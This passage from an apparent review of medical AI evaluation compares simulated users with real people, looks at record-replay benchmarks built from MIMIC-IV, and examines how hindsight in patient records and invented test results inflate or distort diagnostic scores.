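The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, compared with under 34.5% and under 44.2% for people. All four figures are for the user's final answer, so the 60.7% is not comparable with the 66–73% for chatbots in conversation.

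The simulated users also varied much less than people, so ten runs of a scenario were close to one patient repeated ten times. In 26 of the 30 combinations of ten scenarios and three chatbots, the simulated users chose the right course of action in either all ten runs or none. If each run had an independent 50% chance of being right, this would happen in about one combination in 500.

The published margin of error for the 57.3% figure is 5.6 points, which is correct if the 300 conversations are independent. If they predict accuracy on other scenarios only about as well as 30 independent conversations would, the margin is about 18 points.

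To find out whether simulated users had trouble with the same scenarios as people, the researchers fitted a straight line for each chatbot:

human accuracy on a scenario = a + b × simulated accuracy on that scenario

Here a is a constant and b is the slope. With a slope of 1, people score 20 points higher, on average, on a scenario where simulated users score 20 points higher. The simulated scores might all be too high, but subtracting a fixed amount would correct them. With a slope of 0, people do equally well, on average, on scenarios that simulated users find easy and on those they find hard, so the simulated score doesn't help predict the human one.

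| Chatbot | Slope for conditions | Slope for course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 ± 0.34 | 0.33 ± 0.25 |
| Llama 3 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |
| Command R+ | −0.01 ± 0.51 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |

For conditions, all three slopes are near zero, so a developer who improved a chatbot on the scenarios where simulated users failed would have had no reason to expect real people to fail on the same ones. For the course of action, the simulation had some predictive value. GPT-4o's slope of 0.33 means that people would do 33 percentage points better on a scenario that simulated users always got right than on one that simulated users always got wrong.

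The margins are wide because each line is based on ten scenarios. They are compatible with a weak relationship for conditions, and even with a slope of about 0.5 for Command R+. Chance errors in the simulated scores would also pull the slopes towards zero. But all six margins exclude a slope of 1, so the results rule out a simple correction by a fixed amount.

The slopes compare scenarios rather than chatbots, so a simulation could mispredict which illnesses give people trouble and still rank the chatbots correctly. Three chatbots are too few to check this. The experiment also tested only cooperative simulated users who had a full description of the case. Simulated users who forget or withhold information might match people better.

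A model's score on exam questions was also largely unrelated to the results of the people who used it. Bean and colleagues compared the two using 236 MedQA questions chosen to match the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

### How far the Oxford results apply

The participants were not ill, so the 66–73% could be too low or too high for real patients. Real patients might do better, because someone with a gallstone can feel where it hurts, whereas a participant had to find the location in a text and decide to copy it. Someone in pain may also try harder than a volunteer earning £2.25. But real patients have no doctor's description to copy from and may be frightened or confused, which could make them do worse. The comparison with simulated users is more reliable, because people and language models worked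 from the same scenarios.

A different set of ten scenarios might have given different figures, however many people took part. The ten used in the test clearly described common conditions, and all four doctors who listed possible diagnoses included the intended one. Rarer or less typical illnesses might lead to larger losses, or to smaller ones if people who don't recognise an illness rely more on the chatbot.

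The importance of the final figure depends on who will use the system. If people consult a chatbot alone at home, their own conclusion is the outcome that matters, because a correct suggestion does not help them if they ignore it. If a doctor reads the system's list before seeing the patient, the patient's conclusion matters much less. The 34.5% measures what users concluded, not the accuracy of a diagnostic dialogue system, so comparing it with the 91% AMIE scored with actors would be misleading. AMIE's figure comes from the system's own ranked list, after a consultation in which it was supposed to ask the questions.

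Even the 66–73% is not directly comparable with AMIE's score. The Oxford team tested general-purpose chatbots with untrained users, while the AMIE studies tested a specialised system with actors who had a medical background or professional training. The scenarios and scoring also differed. Researchers could separate the effect of the participants from the other differences by testing the same system on the same scenarios with both actors and members of the public.

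A stronger objection is that the models are old. The team collected its data between August and October 2024, and none of the three models is close to the current state of the art. Newer models may ask more follow-up questions and explain their suggestions better, which would address both losses. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance, but add that better scores on medical tests may not carry over to use by people. The models already scored 94.9% when given the full scenario, so they could improve by at most about 5 points there, and most of the possible gain was in the conversation.

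The scenarios were new when Bean and colleagues used them. Both the scenarios and the conversations are now public, so other teams can run the same test with newer models. They would also need some unpublished cases, because the newer models may have been trained on the public ones.

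## Tests that replay real patients' records

In a record replay, researchers test an AI system on the hospital records of real patients, who had the illnesses that actors and volunteers can only describe. Each record contains the patient's temperature, blood results and scans, and the diagnosis the doctors reached. The researchers release the findings to the system, usually when it asks for them, and compare its diagnosis with the doctors'. They still decide which patients to include and how much of each record to release, and both decisions affect the score.

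### How a record becomes a test case

Many of these tests use MIMIC-IV, the database of anonymised hospital records that also supplied some of AgentClinic's cases. It covers almost 300,000 patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024), Hager, Jungmann and colleagues turned part of the database into a test called MIMIC-CDM (for "clinical decision making"). It contains the records of 2,400 people who came to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Of these, 957 had appendicitis, 648 an inflamed gallbladder, 538 an inflamed pancreas and 257 diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall.

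To choose the admissions, the researchers first searched the database's diagnosis codes for the four diseases, then checked each discharge summary and kept a patient only if one of the four was the first diagnosis on it. They dropped anyone who had two of the four diseases, and anyone without a physical examination, laboratory tests or an abdominal scan on record. They also dropped patients whose history already named the disease, most of whom had come from another hospital after being diagnosed there.

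Hager and colleagues then had to decide how much of the hospital stay to include. Doctors often repeat a blood test every day, and later results reflect treatment as well as disease, so the researchers kept only the first result of each laboratory test, starting one day before admission. This is a loose cutoff, because the model still has access to the result of a test that doctors first ordered on the third day. Other researchers stop the record at a fixed moment, such as the end of triage.

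The researchers then had to hide the diagnosis. A radiologist's report usually has one section describing what the scan shows and another interpreting it, so they kept only the description. They replaced any remaining mention of the patient's main diagnosis with three underscores.

The model starts with the history of present illness, a doctor's written account of the symptoms that brought the patient in. It can then request a physical examination, a laboratory test or a scan. A dictionary of synonyms matches each request to the record, and the model receives only the results of the tests and scans named in the request. If the hospital never did a test, the result is reported as unavailable and the model has to try something else, whereas the gatekeeper in Microsoft's test would have made up a plausible result.

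Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, used fixed rules and language models to convert 300,720 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV into searchable tables. Three doctors checked samples and found at least 92% of the extracted items correct in every section they reviewed. The team then kept only admissions with enough evidence for a diagnosis, for example by requiring an electrocardiogram for a heart attack. That left 27,963 admissions, from which they drew 10,000 cases covering 19 diseases.

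In *MTDiag*, Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) wanted patients who might plausibly have consulted a chatbot instead of going to hospital. They narrowed 425,087 emergency visits to 68,346 patients. One step removed people who came by ambulance or rated their pain above 8 out of 10. Among patients the hospital went on to admit, this step removed 59% of the visits that were still left. It would have excluded the woman with the inflamed gallbladder if she had rated her pain 9, even though she typed her symptoms into a chat.

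For admitted patients, Chouayfati and colleagues also required at least one discharge diagnosis to match a diagnosis from the emergency department. They considered it unfair to expect a model to find a disease that the emergency doctors could not yet detect, but they acknowledge that this requirement may bias the data in the model's favour. The requirement excludes patients whose disease the emergency doctors missed, who had the most to gain from a good second opinion.

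These test sets therefore contain real patients' records, but the mix of diseases differs from what doctors see in practice. Everyone in MIMIC-CDM has exactly one of four diseases, while an emergency doctor also sees people with abdominal pain from dozens of other causes, and some whose pain is never explained.

### Reading, requesting and interviewing

Researchers can present the same record, such as that of the woman with the inflamed gallbladder, in three ways, and each tests a different skill.

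In the simplest format, the system reads the record up to some point and names a diagnosis, without having to decide what to ask or which tests to order. Hager and colleagues made a version of MIMIC-CDM in this format, which supplies the history, examination, relevant blood results and abdominal scans all at once.

In the second format, the system has to request findings. For example, it reads that a 41-year-old woman has had pain under the right ribs since yesterday, asks for an abdominal ultrasound, and receives the radiologist's description of a thickened gallbladder wall. This tests whether the system can choose useful examinations and recognise when it has enough evidence. It doesn't test whether the system can take a history, because a doctor has already asked where the pain was, left out what seemed irrelevant, and written the rest in medical language.

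In the third format, a simulated patient answers questions from the history in the record, so the system has to ask for details such as where the pain is. This is the closest of the three formats to a consultation, but the patient's words are still artificial, and the patient model can use only what the doctor wrote down.

Many results described as tests on real patient data come from the first format, even though its scores are the least informative about a diagnostic dialogue system.

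### Language models and doctors in 2024

Hager and colleagues compared five language models with four hospital doctors on 80 patients from MIMIC-CDM, 20 with each of four diseases. The models and doctors received each patient's full record. The doctors also diagnosed 20 patients with other conditions, such as a hernia, so that they wouldn't notice the test focused on four diseases. The doctors were right 88.8% of the time on average, and the models scored 16 to 25 points lower.

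Meditron, a model with extra training on medical text, lost points over wording because it diagnosed most of the gallbladder patients with "gallstones" and didn't mention inflammation. The lenient scorer in the first section's example might have accepted that diagnosis.

Three of the models could also follow the instructions for requesting findings. The researchers ran them on all 2,400 patients in both formats.

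| Model | Full record | Findings on request | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% | 12.9 |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% | 11.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% | 13.3 |

The patients were the same in both columns, so the drop comes from the format. Part of the reason is that the models didn't order the tests they needed. Of the patients with an inflamed pancreas, OASST ordered a pancreatic enzyme test for only 56.5% and diagnosed 44.1% correctly. WizardLM ordered a physical examination in 63.9% of cases, although guidelines for all four diseases recommend one.

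The models also handled the full record badly. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on the gallbladder patients was 18.5 percentage points higher when it received only the history and the scan reports than when it received everything. It also often failed to recognise whether a blood result was below, within or above the normal range, even with the range printed beside it. If the models had made better use of the full records, the measured drop in accuracy from having to request findings might have been larger.

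These results are now dated. All five models were versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and they could take in only about 2,400 words at a time. Better models existed even then, but the terms for using MIMIC data barred researchers from sending it to outside companies' servers, so Hager and colleagues could not test GPT-4. Their conclusion that language models diagnosed worse than doctors was correct for the models they tested, but the study provided little evidence about the strongest ones.

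### Newer models on the same records

By 2025, researchers could run commercial models on MIMIC data inside secure hospital and university systems. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, tested eight models on the records of 1,190 MIMIC-CDM patients, providing findings when the models requested them. Scores ranged from 61.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 78.0% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

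The improvement over 2024 is real but smaller than it looks. Hager and colleagues calculated accuracy for each disease and averaged the four figures, while Bedi and colleagues counted every patient equally. Appendicitis, the easiest disease for the older models, makes up 40% of the cases. OASST got 82.0% of the appendicitis cases right and averaged about 46% on the other three diseases. If its accuracy was similar across those three, counting every patient equally would raise its overall score from 54.9% to about 60%. *MedGuideX* (2026) uses yet another mix, with 250 patients for each disease. Differences in case mix alone can therefore change a score on MIMIC-CDM by several points.

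Bedi and colleagues also divided the work among three models, choosing the best one for ordering tests, the best for interpreting blood results and the best for naming the diagnosis. This combination was right in 67.7% of cases, while another team of models, chosen without regard to the models' scores on each task, was right in 77.4%. Across all the systems they tested, there was almost no correlation between how efficiently a system ordered the recommended tests and how often it was right.

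The most recent results are from November 2026. Schwethelm and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2024 study, ran newer models on the full MIMIC-CDM records and on their own 10,000 cases, providing findings on request. "Reasoning" in the table means the model worked through the case at length before answering.

| Model | Full record, 4 diseases | Findings on request, 19 diseases |
|---|---|---|
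| Gemini 3.5 Flash, minimal reasoning | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high reasoning | 88.6% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3.6 35B, no reasoning | 90.4% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.6 35B, reasoning | 89.3% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal reasoning | 87.4% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 82.0% | 51.3% |

On the full records, all but the smallest model scored about as well as the four doctors had on their 80 patients. Even Qwen3.5 2B, which has about a thirty-fifth as many parameters as the 2024 models, scored higher than any of those models. Most of the models in the table are small or inexpensive, so the strongest current models may score higher still.

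Gemini 3.5 Flash scores less than a point lower when it has to request findings, but the two columns cover different patients and diseases, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of requesting them. In the second test the models also received the names of the 19 possible diseases, which makes the task easier, whereas Hager and colleagues gave no such list. The 2024 drop of 11 to 13 points therefore has no proper counterpart for 2026. Running the newer models on the original 2,400 patients in both formats would provide one.

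Comparisons within a column are safer because every model was tested on the same cases. The best and worst models were 8 points apart on full records and 37 points apart when models had to request findings. Qwen3.5 2B seems to have enough medical knowledge to interpret a full record but can't manage an investigation. Almost a third of its requests were repeats or exceeded the limits. Qwen3.6 did best on full records but came fourth when it had to request findings, although second, third and fourth place were nearly tied. Scores on full records would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a model that has to gather its own evidence.

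More requests didn't always help. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's requests per case fell from 7.2 to 3.7, while its accuracy rose by 2.3 points. For patients with an inflamed pancreas, it obtained every recommended type of blood test in 47% of cases, down from 79%. The extra requests may not have helped because a single scan report is often enough to make the diagnosis. In the original MIMIC-CDM data, radiologists described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or full of fluid in 83% of their reports on patients with appendicitis.

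### A system that learned from the other patients

DxEvolve has the highest published score on the 80 patients whom the doctors diagnosed. The system keeps notes on past cases and consults them when a new patient seems similar. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was right in 90.4% of these cases when it had to request findings itself. The doctors, who had the full records, scored 88.8%.

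A difference of 1.6 points is a little more than one patient in 80, so it doesn't show that DxEvolve is better. The conditions were also unequal. DxEvolve had less information about each patient, since it had to ask for everything beyond the history. But its notes came from the other MIMIC-CDM patients, who all had one of the same four diseases and had gone to the same hospital. The doctors had 2 to 29 years of experience, but no such collection of cases to consult. Ren and colleagues treat the doctors' score as a reference point, not a head-to-head comparison.

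The notes account for most of the system's advantage. On a separate set of 400 MIMIC-CDM patients, DxEvolve was on average 11.2% more accurate than the same language models in Hager and colleagues' original setup, and 9.1% more accurate than a version without notes.

Ren and colleagues then tried the system on 293 patients from the Chinese PLA General Hospital. For the diseases that also occur in MIMIC-CDM, the notes now added 5%. For liver abscesses and urinary tract infections, which the notes didn't cover, they added 4.5%. What the system learned evidently carries over to another hospital and even to other diseases, but roughly half of the benefit seems to have depended on testing it on patients from the hospital where it had learned.

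### Emergency notes at three points in care

The tests described so far chose patients by disease. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues chose them at random from the emergency department of the same Boston hospital, which makes their case mix much closer to what doctors face. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, April 2026), they gave OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians the unedited notes available on 76 patients at triage, after a doctor's first assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care.

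At triage, o1 found the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases (51 of 76), according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The two physicians did so in 55.3% (42) and 50.0% (38). The model's lead of 9 to 13 patients is substantial, but it could easily have been much larger or smaller with a different group of 76 patients.

The 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* had three more cases. It gives the physicians' scores at all three points, as well as the o1 scores mentioned earlier.

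| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After a doctor's first assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The first physician trailed o1 by 11 points at triage and by 4 at admission, while the second trailed by the most after the first assessment, at 19 points. The researchers emphasise that o1's advantage was greatest when there was least information, but this was true only against the first physician. With two physicians and 79 patients, the pattern is suggestive at best.

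Two other physicians scored the lists of diagnoses without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a human or an AI, they answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time, so a preference for human or AI answers is unlikely to explain the result.

Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said of the model, "It works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department," according to Smithsonian Magazine. The study supports this for reading notes, but at triage a nurse had already met the patient, asked the first questions and decided what to write down. Neither o1 nor the physicians could ask anything further, and a physician who can see the patient may gain more from asking questions than a model gains from typing them. The preprint also describes the emergency experiment as a proof of concept, because emergency doctors mostly have to decide who needs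 treatment first and who can go home, and a full diagnosis often comes later.

o1's scores are lower than the 82% to 90% that newer models reached on full MIMIC-CDM records. o1 is an older model, but the tests differ as well. A random emergency patient can have any disease, and a triage note contains no scan. The figures from *Science* are probably the better guide to how often a model of that generation would have been right about the next patient through the door.

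### Simulated patients built from records

Unlike these systems, MIRA, a diagnostic system described in *Nature* in June 2026, had to question a simulated patient. The test used more than 500 emergency cases, and the simulated patient could reveal only the history documented in the record. MIRA was right in 88.9% of cases across eight groups of diseases.

Restricting the patient model in this way prevents it from inventing symptoms or denying ones that the case doesn't mention, as ordinary simulated patients may do. But a documented history is still a doctor's summary. If the woman with the inflamed gallbladder rambled for five minutes about a family dinner before mentioning her pain, the record would contain the pain and perhaps the dinner, so the patient model would give the system a story that a doctor had already sorted. The 88.9% also applies to eight groups of diseases, so it isn't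 an estimate of accuracy for everyone who comes to an emergency department.

MTDiag controls the simulated patient more tightly. Chouayfati and colleagues break each record down into separate facts, such as a symptom, when it began and what makes it worse. UserLM-8B, a language model trained to write like a person using a chatbot, then turns each fact into several possible sentences. One might be precise, another colloquial, and a third might report what the patient's wife has noticed. During the conversation, a second model only chooses which of these sentences to send, so it can pick an unhelpful one but can't add a new symptom. Researchers can check all the sentences before the test begins.

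The records also allow Chouayfati and colleagues to score the questions. For each disease, they take a list of associated symptoms from a medical database and calculate

symptom recall = (relevant symptoms the system asked about) / (all relevant symptoms)

One example is a patient who has had a headache for three weeks. The cause is giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can lead to blindness. In one sample conversation, the system asks about a tender scalp, pain on chewing and changes in vision, and identifies the disease. In the other, it asks about stress, screen time and drinking enough water, and diagnoses a tension headache.

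Under one proposed measure, a system gets credit only if its diagnosis is correct and its questions were relevant enough. This would deny credit for lucky guesses, but it might also penalize a system for taking a shortcut that a good doctor would take, since one well-chosen question can sometimes make ten others unnecessary. Test ordering and accuracy were almost unrelated in the MIMIC-CDM results, which is a reason to report the two separately.

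### One system on several case sources

When scores differ between studies, the difference could come from the cases or from the systems. Testing one system on several case sources rules out a difference between systems. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *HeartAgent*, with a heart disease system that reads a patient's notes and lists possible diagnoses without asking questions. They ran it with three language models, so the table shows ranges.

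| Case source | Cases | Heart diseases covered | Average length of notes | Top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 200 | 56 | 1,174 words | 57.5–60.0% |
| University of Minnesota records | 300 | 86 | 1,221 words | 56.0–59.2% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* cases | 30 | 28 | 618 words | 55.6–56.7% |

"Top-3 accuracy" here probably means the share of the experts' reference diagnoses, three per case, that a system listed. HeartAgent scored 55.6% on the 30 journal cases, which matches 50 of 90 reference diagnoses. Ordinary top-3 accuracy counts cases, so it would be a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 53.3% or 56.7%. If this reading is right, a system could list the patient's actual disease every time and still score badly because its other diagnoses differed from the experts'. Two cardiologists working together scored only 65.0% on 100 of the MIMIC cases, compared with 59.7%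 for HeartAgent.

The scores are nearly the same for all three sources, so there is little difference for case mix to explain. For the journal cases, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 48% to 65%, wide enough that a real difference in either direction could go undetected.

The sources may also differ in difficulty despite their similar scores. The journal's cases are teaching puzzles, which should lower the score, but they have been edited down to half the length of a hospital note, which may raise it. The MIMIC cases included heart tracings and ultrasound data that the Minnesota cases lacked. HeartAgent could also look up similar patients in a collection of 4,000 other MIMIC notes. Without that collection, its accuracy on the MIMIC cases fell by 2 to 3.5 points, which is about how much higher it had scored on them than on the journal cases. To separate these effects, Zhou and colleagues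 would have to report accuracy for the same diseases in each source, with the same kinds of information.

DxEvolve's overall accuracy was similar at a hospital in Boston and one in Beijing, but it did worse in Beijing on appendicitis and inflamed gallbladders and better on inflamed pancreases. With a different mix of these three diseases, either hospital could have had the higher overall accuracy. Ren and colleagues suggest that the hospitals investigate and document these diseases differently.

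Such comparisons matter because so much of the evidence comes from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. Its records make up MIMIC-IV, from which MIMIC-CDM and Schwethelm and colleagues' 10,000 cases are drawn, and the emergency cases in *Science* also come from there. Doctors at one hospital share habits of ordering tests and writing notes, so agreement between these studies is weaker confirmation than it seems.

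MTDiag could make sources easier to compare because it puts three of them into the same format: 1.3 million synthetic patients from DDXPlus, the 68,346 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV, and 415 cases from published reports. The same simulated patient can present all of them, so the style of conversation wouldn't change with the source. Chouayfati and colleagues leave testing diagnostic systems to future work, so there are no scores yet.

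Overall scores on the three sources would mostly reflect case mix, because DDXPlus covers only 49 diseases and journals publish case reports on unusual patients. A tester could instead compare a system's accuracy on one disease that occurs in all three. Even then, the published reports would probably describe patients whose disease looked like something else.

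## What records leave out and give away

The records in these tests come from real patients, but they contain answers only to questions that a clinician asked and wrote down, and results only from tests that someone ordered. They also contain information that nobody had when the patient arrived. The missing information can raise or lower a system's score, while the later information usually raises it.

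### When the record has no answer

A man comes to hospital with a fever and pain low on the right side of his belly. He could have appendicitis or typhoid fever, an infection that people in rich countries mostly catch abroad. A diagnosis system being tested on his case asks whether he has travelled recently, but his record doesn't mention travel, either because the doctor never asked or because she didn't write down the reply. The test's designers can have it reply that no answer is available, treat the missing answer as a "no", or use a language model to invent one.

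An invented example shows how each choice affects the score. Of 100 such patients, 60 have appendicitis and 40 have typhoid. 90% of the typhoid patients and 10% of the appendicitis patients have been abroad, but none of the 100 records mentions it. The system names whichever disease is more likely after the reply.

| Reply to the question about travel | Typhoid patients diagnosed correctly | Appendicitis patients diagnosed correctly | Accuracy |
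|---|---|---|---|
| The patients' true answers | 36 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 90% |
| "No answer available" | 0 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 60% |
| Always "no" | 0 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 60% |
| Invented to fit the diagnosis | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 100% |
| Invented without regard to the diagnosis | 17 of 40 | 35 of 60 | 52% |

Refusing and answering "no" both lose 30 points here, but a refusal leaves the probability of typhoid at 40%, which is high enough to justify ordering a blood culture. A false "no" lowers it to about 7%, and the system may then stop investigating.

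The effect of an invented answer depends on what information the model inventing it has. A model that has the diagnosis and always gives the textbook answer makes the patients too easy to diagnose, which is also the risk with the gatekeeper in Microsoft's test. A model that answers "yes" to a question about travel for a random 42% of patients, the true share of travellers in the whole group, does more harm than one that refuses to answer, because the diagnosis system relies on answers that carry no information.

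Tests built on patient records often lack results for the scans a system requests. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a diagnostic system called Decision2Care on 546 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV. The records contained reports for 72% of the CT scans it requested, 63% of the ultrasounds and 15% of the MRIs. For the rest, the system received a message that no report was available.

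They also tried an extreme version of answering "normal" by replacing the results that confirm each disease with normal ones. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 22.2%. An evaluation that answers "normal" only when the record has no result would lower accuracy much less, since the hospital had usually done the decisive test.

When a test refuses a request for information missing from a patient's record, the refusal can be a clue to what the doctors suspected. If doctors note travel mainly when they suspect an infection, a record that doesn't mention travel is evidence for appendicitis, and a system could benefit from asking about travel even when it gets no answer. Microsoft's gatekeeper invents results to avoid this problem. EDBench-CP, a test on emergency patients with chest pain, refuses requests for anything the hospital never did, and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this weakness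 of their test in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*.

Some models also respond badly when a test order is refused. When Hulu-Med, a model adapted to medicine, reached EDBench-CP's limit of 20 steps, two thirds of its steps were repeat orders for tests that the record lacked, most often a CT scan of the blood vessels. Repeating the order is a fault, but in a hospital the first order would normally have produced a scan.

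### What doctors leave out of the chart

Researchers need another account of a visit to find out what its chart omits. A team led by John Peabody got such accounts in 1997 by sending actors unannounced to doctors' clinics. The team's study in *JAMA*, *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), covered four common outpatient conditions and compared the actors' reports of what the doctors did with the doctors' charts and their answers to written vignettes.

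A later study by Peabody's team covered eight types of cases at four sites. His university, UCSF (2004), reported that the doctors scored 73 out of 100 for quality of care according to the actors, 68 on vignettes of the same cases and 63 according to the medical records. The score from the records was therefore about a seventh lower than the score from the actors. The records could have left out a larger share of what the doctors did, because they can also include things a doctor didn't do, which raises the score.

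*Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, found that outpatient records underestimate much of what clinicians do, especially how they counsel patients, but are better evidence of physical examinations, drug doses and laboratory orders. If hospital records are similar, a replay would be more reliable when a system orders a blood test than when it asks a question, which would be a problem for tests of dialogue systems.

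These studies measured quality of care, so they can't be used to estimate how many diagnostic clues are missing from records, and an emergency note from the 2010s may be more complete than a clinic chart from 1997. The studies also don't show that vignettes are better than records for testing AI. The vignettes came closer than the records did to the actors' reports as a measure of what the doctors would do, but that doesn't mean the patients described in them resembled real ones.

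### How the diagnosis gets into the record

Records can contain information that is there only because someone already knew or suspected the diagnosis. This hindsight leakage can come from the history, the choice of tests and the selection of patients.

Most of the histories in MIMIC-IV come from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of the stay. Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries may omit distracting observations, competing explanations and doubts. Suppose a doctor writes up the woman with the inflamed gallbladder after her ultrasound scan. He mentions the pain under her right ribs, the dinner before it and the two earlier attacks, but leaves out the new painkillers that had made him think of an ulcer. His summary is accurate, but a reader couldn't tell that he had considered an ulcer.

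Patient histories often include later information, such as test results or the diagnosis itself. Wu and colleagues used a language model to strip this information from the histories of 9,275 patients with chest pain. The model removed test results from 90% of the histories and a diagnosis from 51%. Bao and colleagues had to drop 325 of their initial 873 admissions because the history disclosed the disease.

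The choice of tests also gives clues to the diagnosis. Of the 9,302 patient visits in EDBench-CP, 1,687 included a CT angiogram of the chest, which can show a clot in the lungs or a tear in the aorta. One of these was the main diagnosis in 316 visits, or 3.4% of the total. If all 316 included the scan, the share among visits with a scan was 19%. A system that requests the scan and is told that a report exists therefore has evidence of a clot or tear before reading the report.

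Choosing cases by their discharge diagnosis favours patients whose doctors diagnosed them correctly. If a hospital sends a man with early appendicitis home with a diagnosis of constipation, he never enters the appendicitis group. Requiring particular test results, as Schwethelm and colleagues do to make sure each case is solvable, favours clear cases even more.

Later information can also mislead a system. In one of Bao and colleagues' cases, the reference diagnosis was an inflamed gallbladder, but the only CT report came from a scan done the day after the hospital removed it. The report described a collection of blood, and Decision2Care diagnosed bleeding in the abdomen. The system lost a point because its diagnosis described the patient's condition after the surgery instead of before.

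### How much the case text helps

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured the effect of each source of hindsight separately. They took 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, covering 50 common groups of diagnoses. For 1,053 of the patients, they prepared four descriptions of the same admission:

- the patient's sex and main complaint
- the triage record, with vital signs, plus allergies and earlier illnesses
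- a summary by a language model, which had instructions to include only what was known before the patient reached hospital
- the history from the discharge summary

As is usual in such tests, a filter rejected any summary that stated the diagnosis. Four language models then read one description at a time and ranked the 50 groups. In a separate experiment, models could also request up to eight examinations and receive the real results. The last column averages the published scores of the same four models.

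| Description | Top-1 accuracy from the text alone | Top-1 accuracy with real results on request |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and complaint | 25.2% | |
| Triage record and earlier illnesses | 25.4% | 30.8% |
| Summary by a language model | 39.7% | 38.3% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 43.6% |

The discharge history raised accuracy by 20 points over the triage record, and the filtered summary raised it by 14. Zhu and colleagues found these gains while exploring the data, so they wrote down a criterion for success and repeated the experiment on 1,091 other patients. The gains in the repeat experiment were 18 and 11 points.

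Deleting the names of diagnoses from every description left the gaps unchanged. Rewriting the triage record as a story added only 1.5 points, so the format explains little of the gaps. The useful words were mostly symptoms, such as "melena" (black stools), which points to bleeding in the gut. In an invented example from Zhu and colleagues, a 68-year-old woman's triage record lists weakness, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The later summary adds two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen for her knee, which would make any doctor think of bleeding even though the summary never mentions it.

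That example also shows why the 14 points are an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. The woman might well have told a nurse about her stools on arrival. MIMIC-IV contains no notes that emergency doctors wrote at the time, so the triage version lacks the patient's own account, which a diagnostic dialogue system is meant to obtain. The 25.4% therefore probably underestimates what these models could do after a good conversation, and the 39.7% may overestimate it. Without notes from the time of arrival, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from hindsight and how much from ordinary history-taking.

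The gap also varied with the disease. The summary raised accuracy by 48 points for a blocked bowel and 34 points for a stroke caused by a blocked artery, but not at all for headache or nausea, where the complaint is already the diagnosis. The mix of cases in a test therefore affects how much hindsight can inflate its score.

Zhu and colleagues tested small models, mostly from 2024, that they could run on their own server. Stronger models might infer more from the clues in a summary, or might need them less. For the four models in the table, the gain from the summary fell from 14 points to about 7.5 when they could request real results, presumably because the results supplied some of the same information.

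Six models received results on request, and their ranking barely changed with the type of description. Only two neighbouring models swapped places between the triage record and the summary. The best of the six would still have ranked first on the inflated scores.

### Test results from a simulator

Test makers have been more careful with the simulators that invent missing results, such as Microsoft's gatekeeper, than with the case text. Zhu and colleagues had five simulators generate laboratory results for 460 patients. They trained statistical models only on real results, then tested how well the models could infer the diagnosis from the invented ones. Telling a simulator the diagnosis improved these inferences by at most 1.4 percentage points.

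The invented results were less informative than real ones. General-purpose language models acting as gatekeepers preserved 16% to 62% of the diagnostic information in real results, depending on the model and how the information was measured. Simulators trained on hospital records preserved 70% to 84%. So the gatekeepers were more like the model that invents travel at random than the one that always gives the textbook answer.

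Some patients have a normal result where their disease usually produces an abnormal one, like the gallbladder patient with a normal white blood cell count. One gatekeeper, however, wrongly reported 61% of these results as abnormal when it had the full history and the diagnosis, and 39% when it had only the patient's sex and complaint.

This may matter for systems that rely on a few decisive values. In 175 patients with diseases usually diagnosed with blood and urine tests, one model's top-5 accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with the gatekeeper's results than with the real ones. Zhu and colleagues chose this group after the main experiment, and the uncertainty range for the difference is about 2 to 14 points, so the finding needs repeating. They tested only laboratory results, and an invented scan report could hint at the diagnosis in words. Microsoft's gatekeeper was not among the five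 they tested.

### Taking the hindsight out

The cleanest remedy is to use notes written at the time. The emergency study in *Science* did this by giving o1 the triage notes of 76 patients. For MIMIC-IV, Wu and colleagues had to reconstruct what a doctor could have written when the patient arrived. They used a language model to keep the symptoms, risk factors and earlier illnesses and remove results, diagnoses and treatment from the current visit. The model's output sometimes labeled a text clean when it still contained a sentence that should have been removed, so a second program checks each history and sends it back if necessary.

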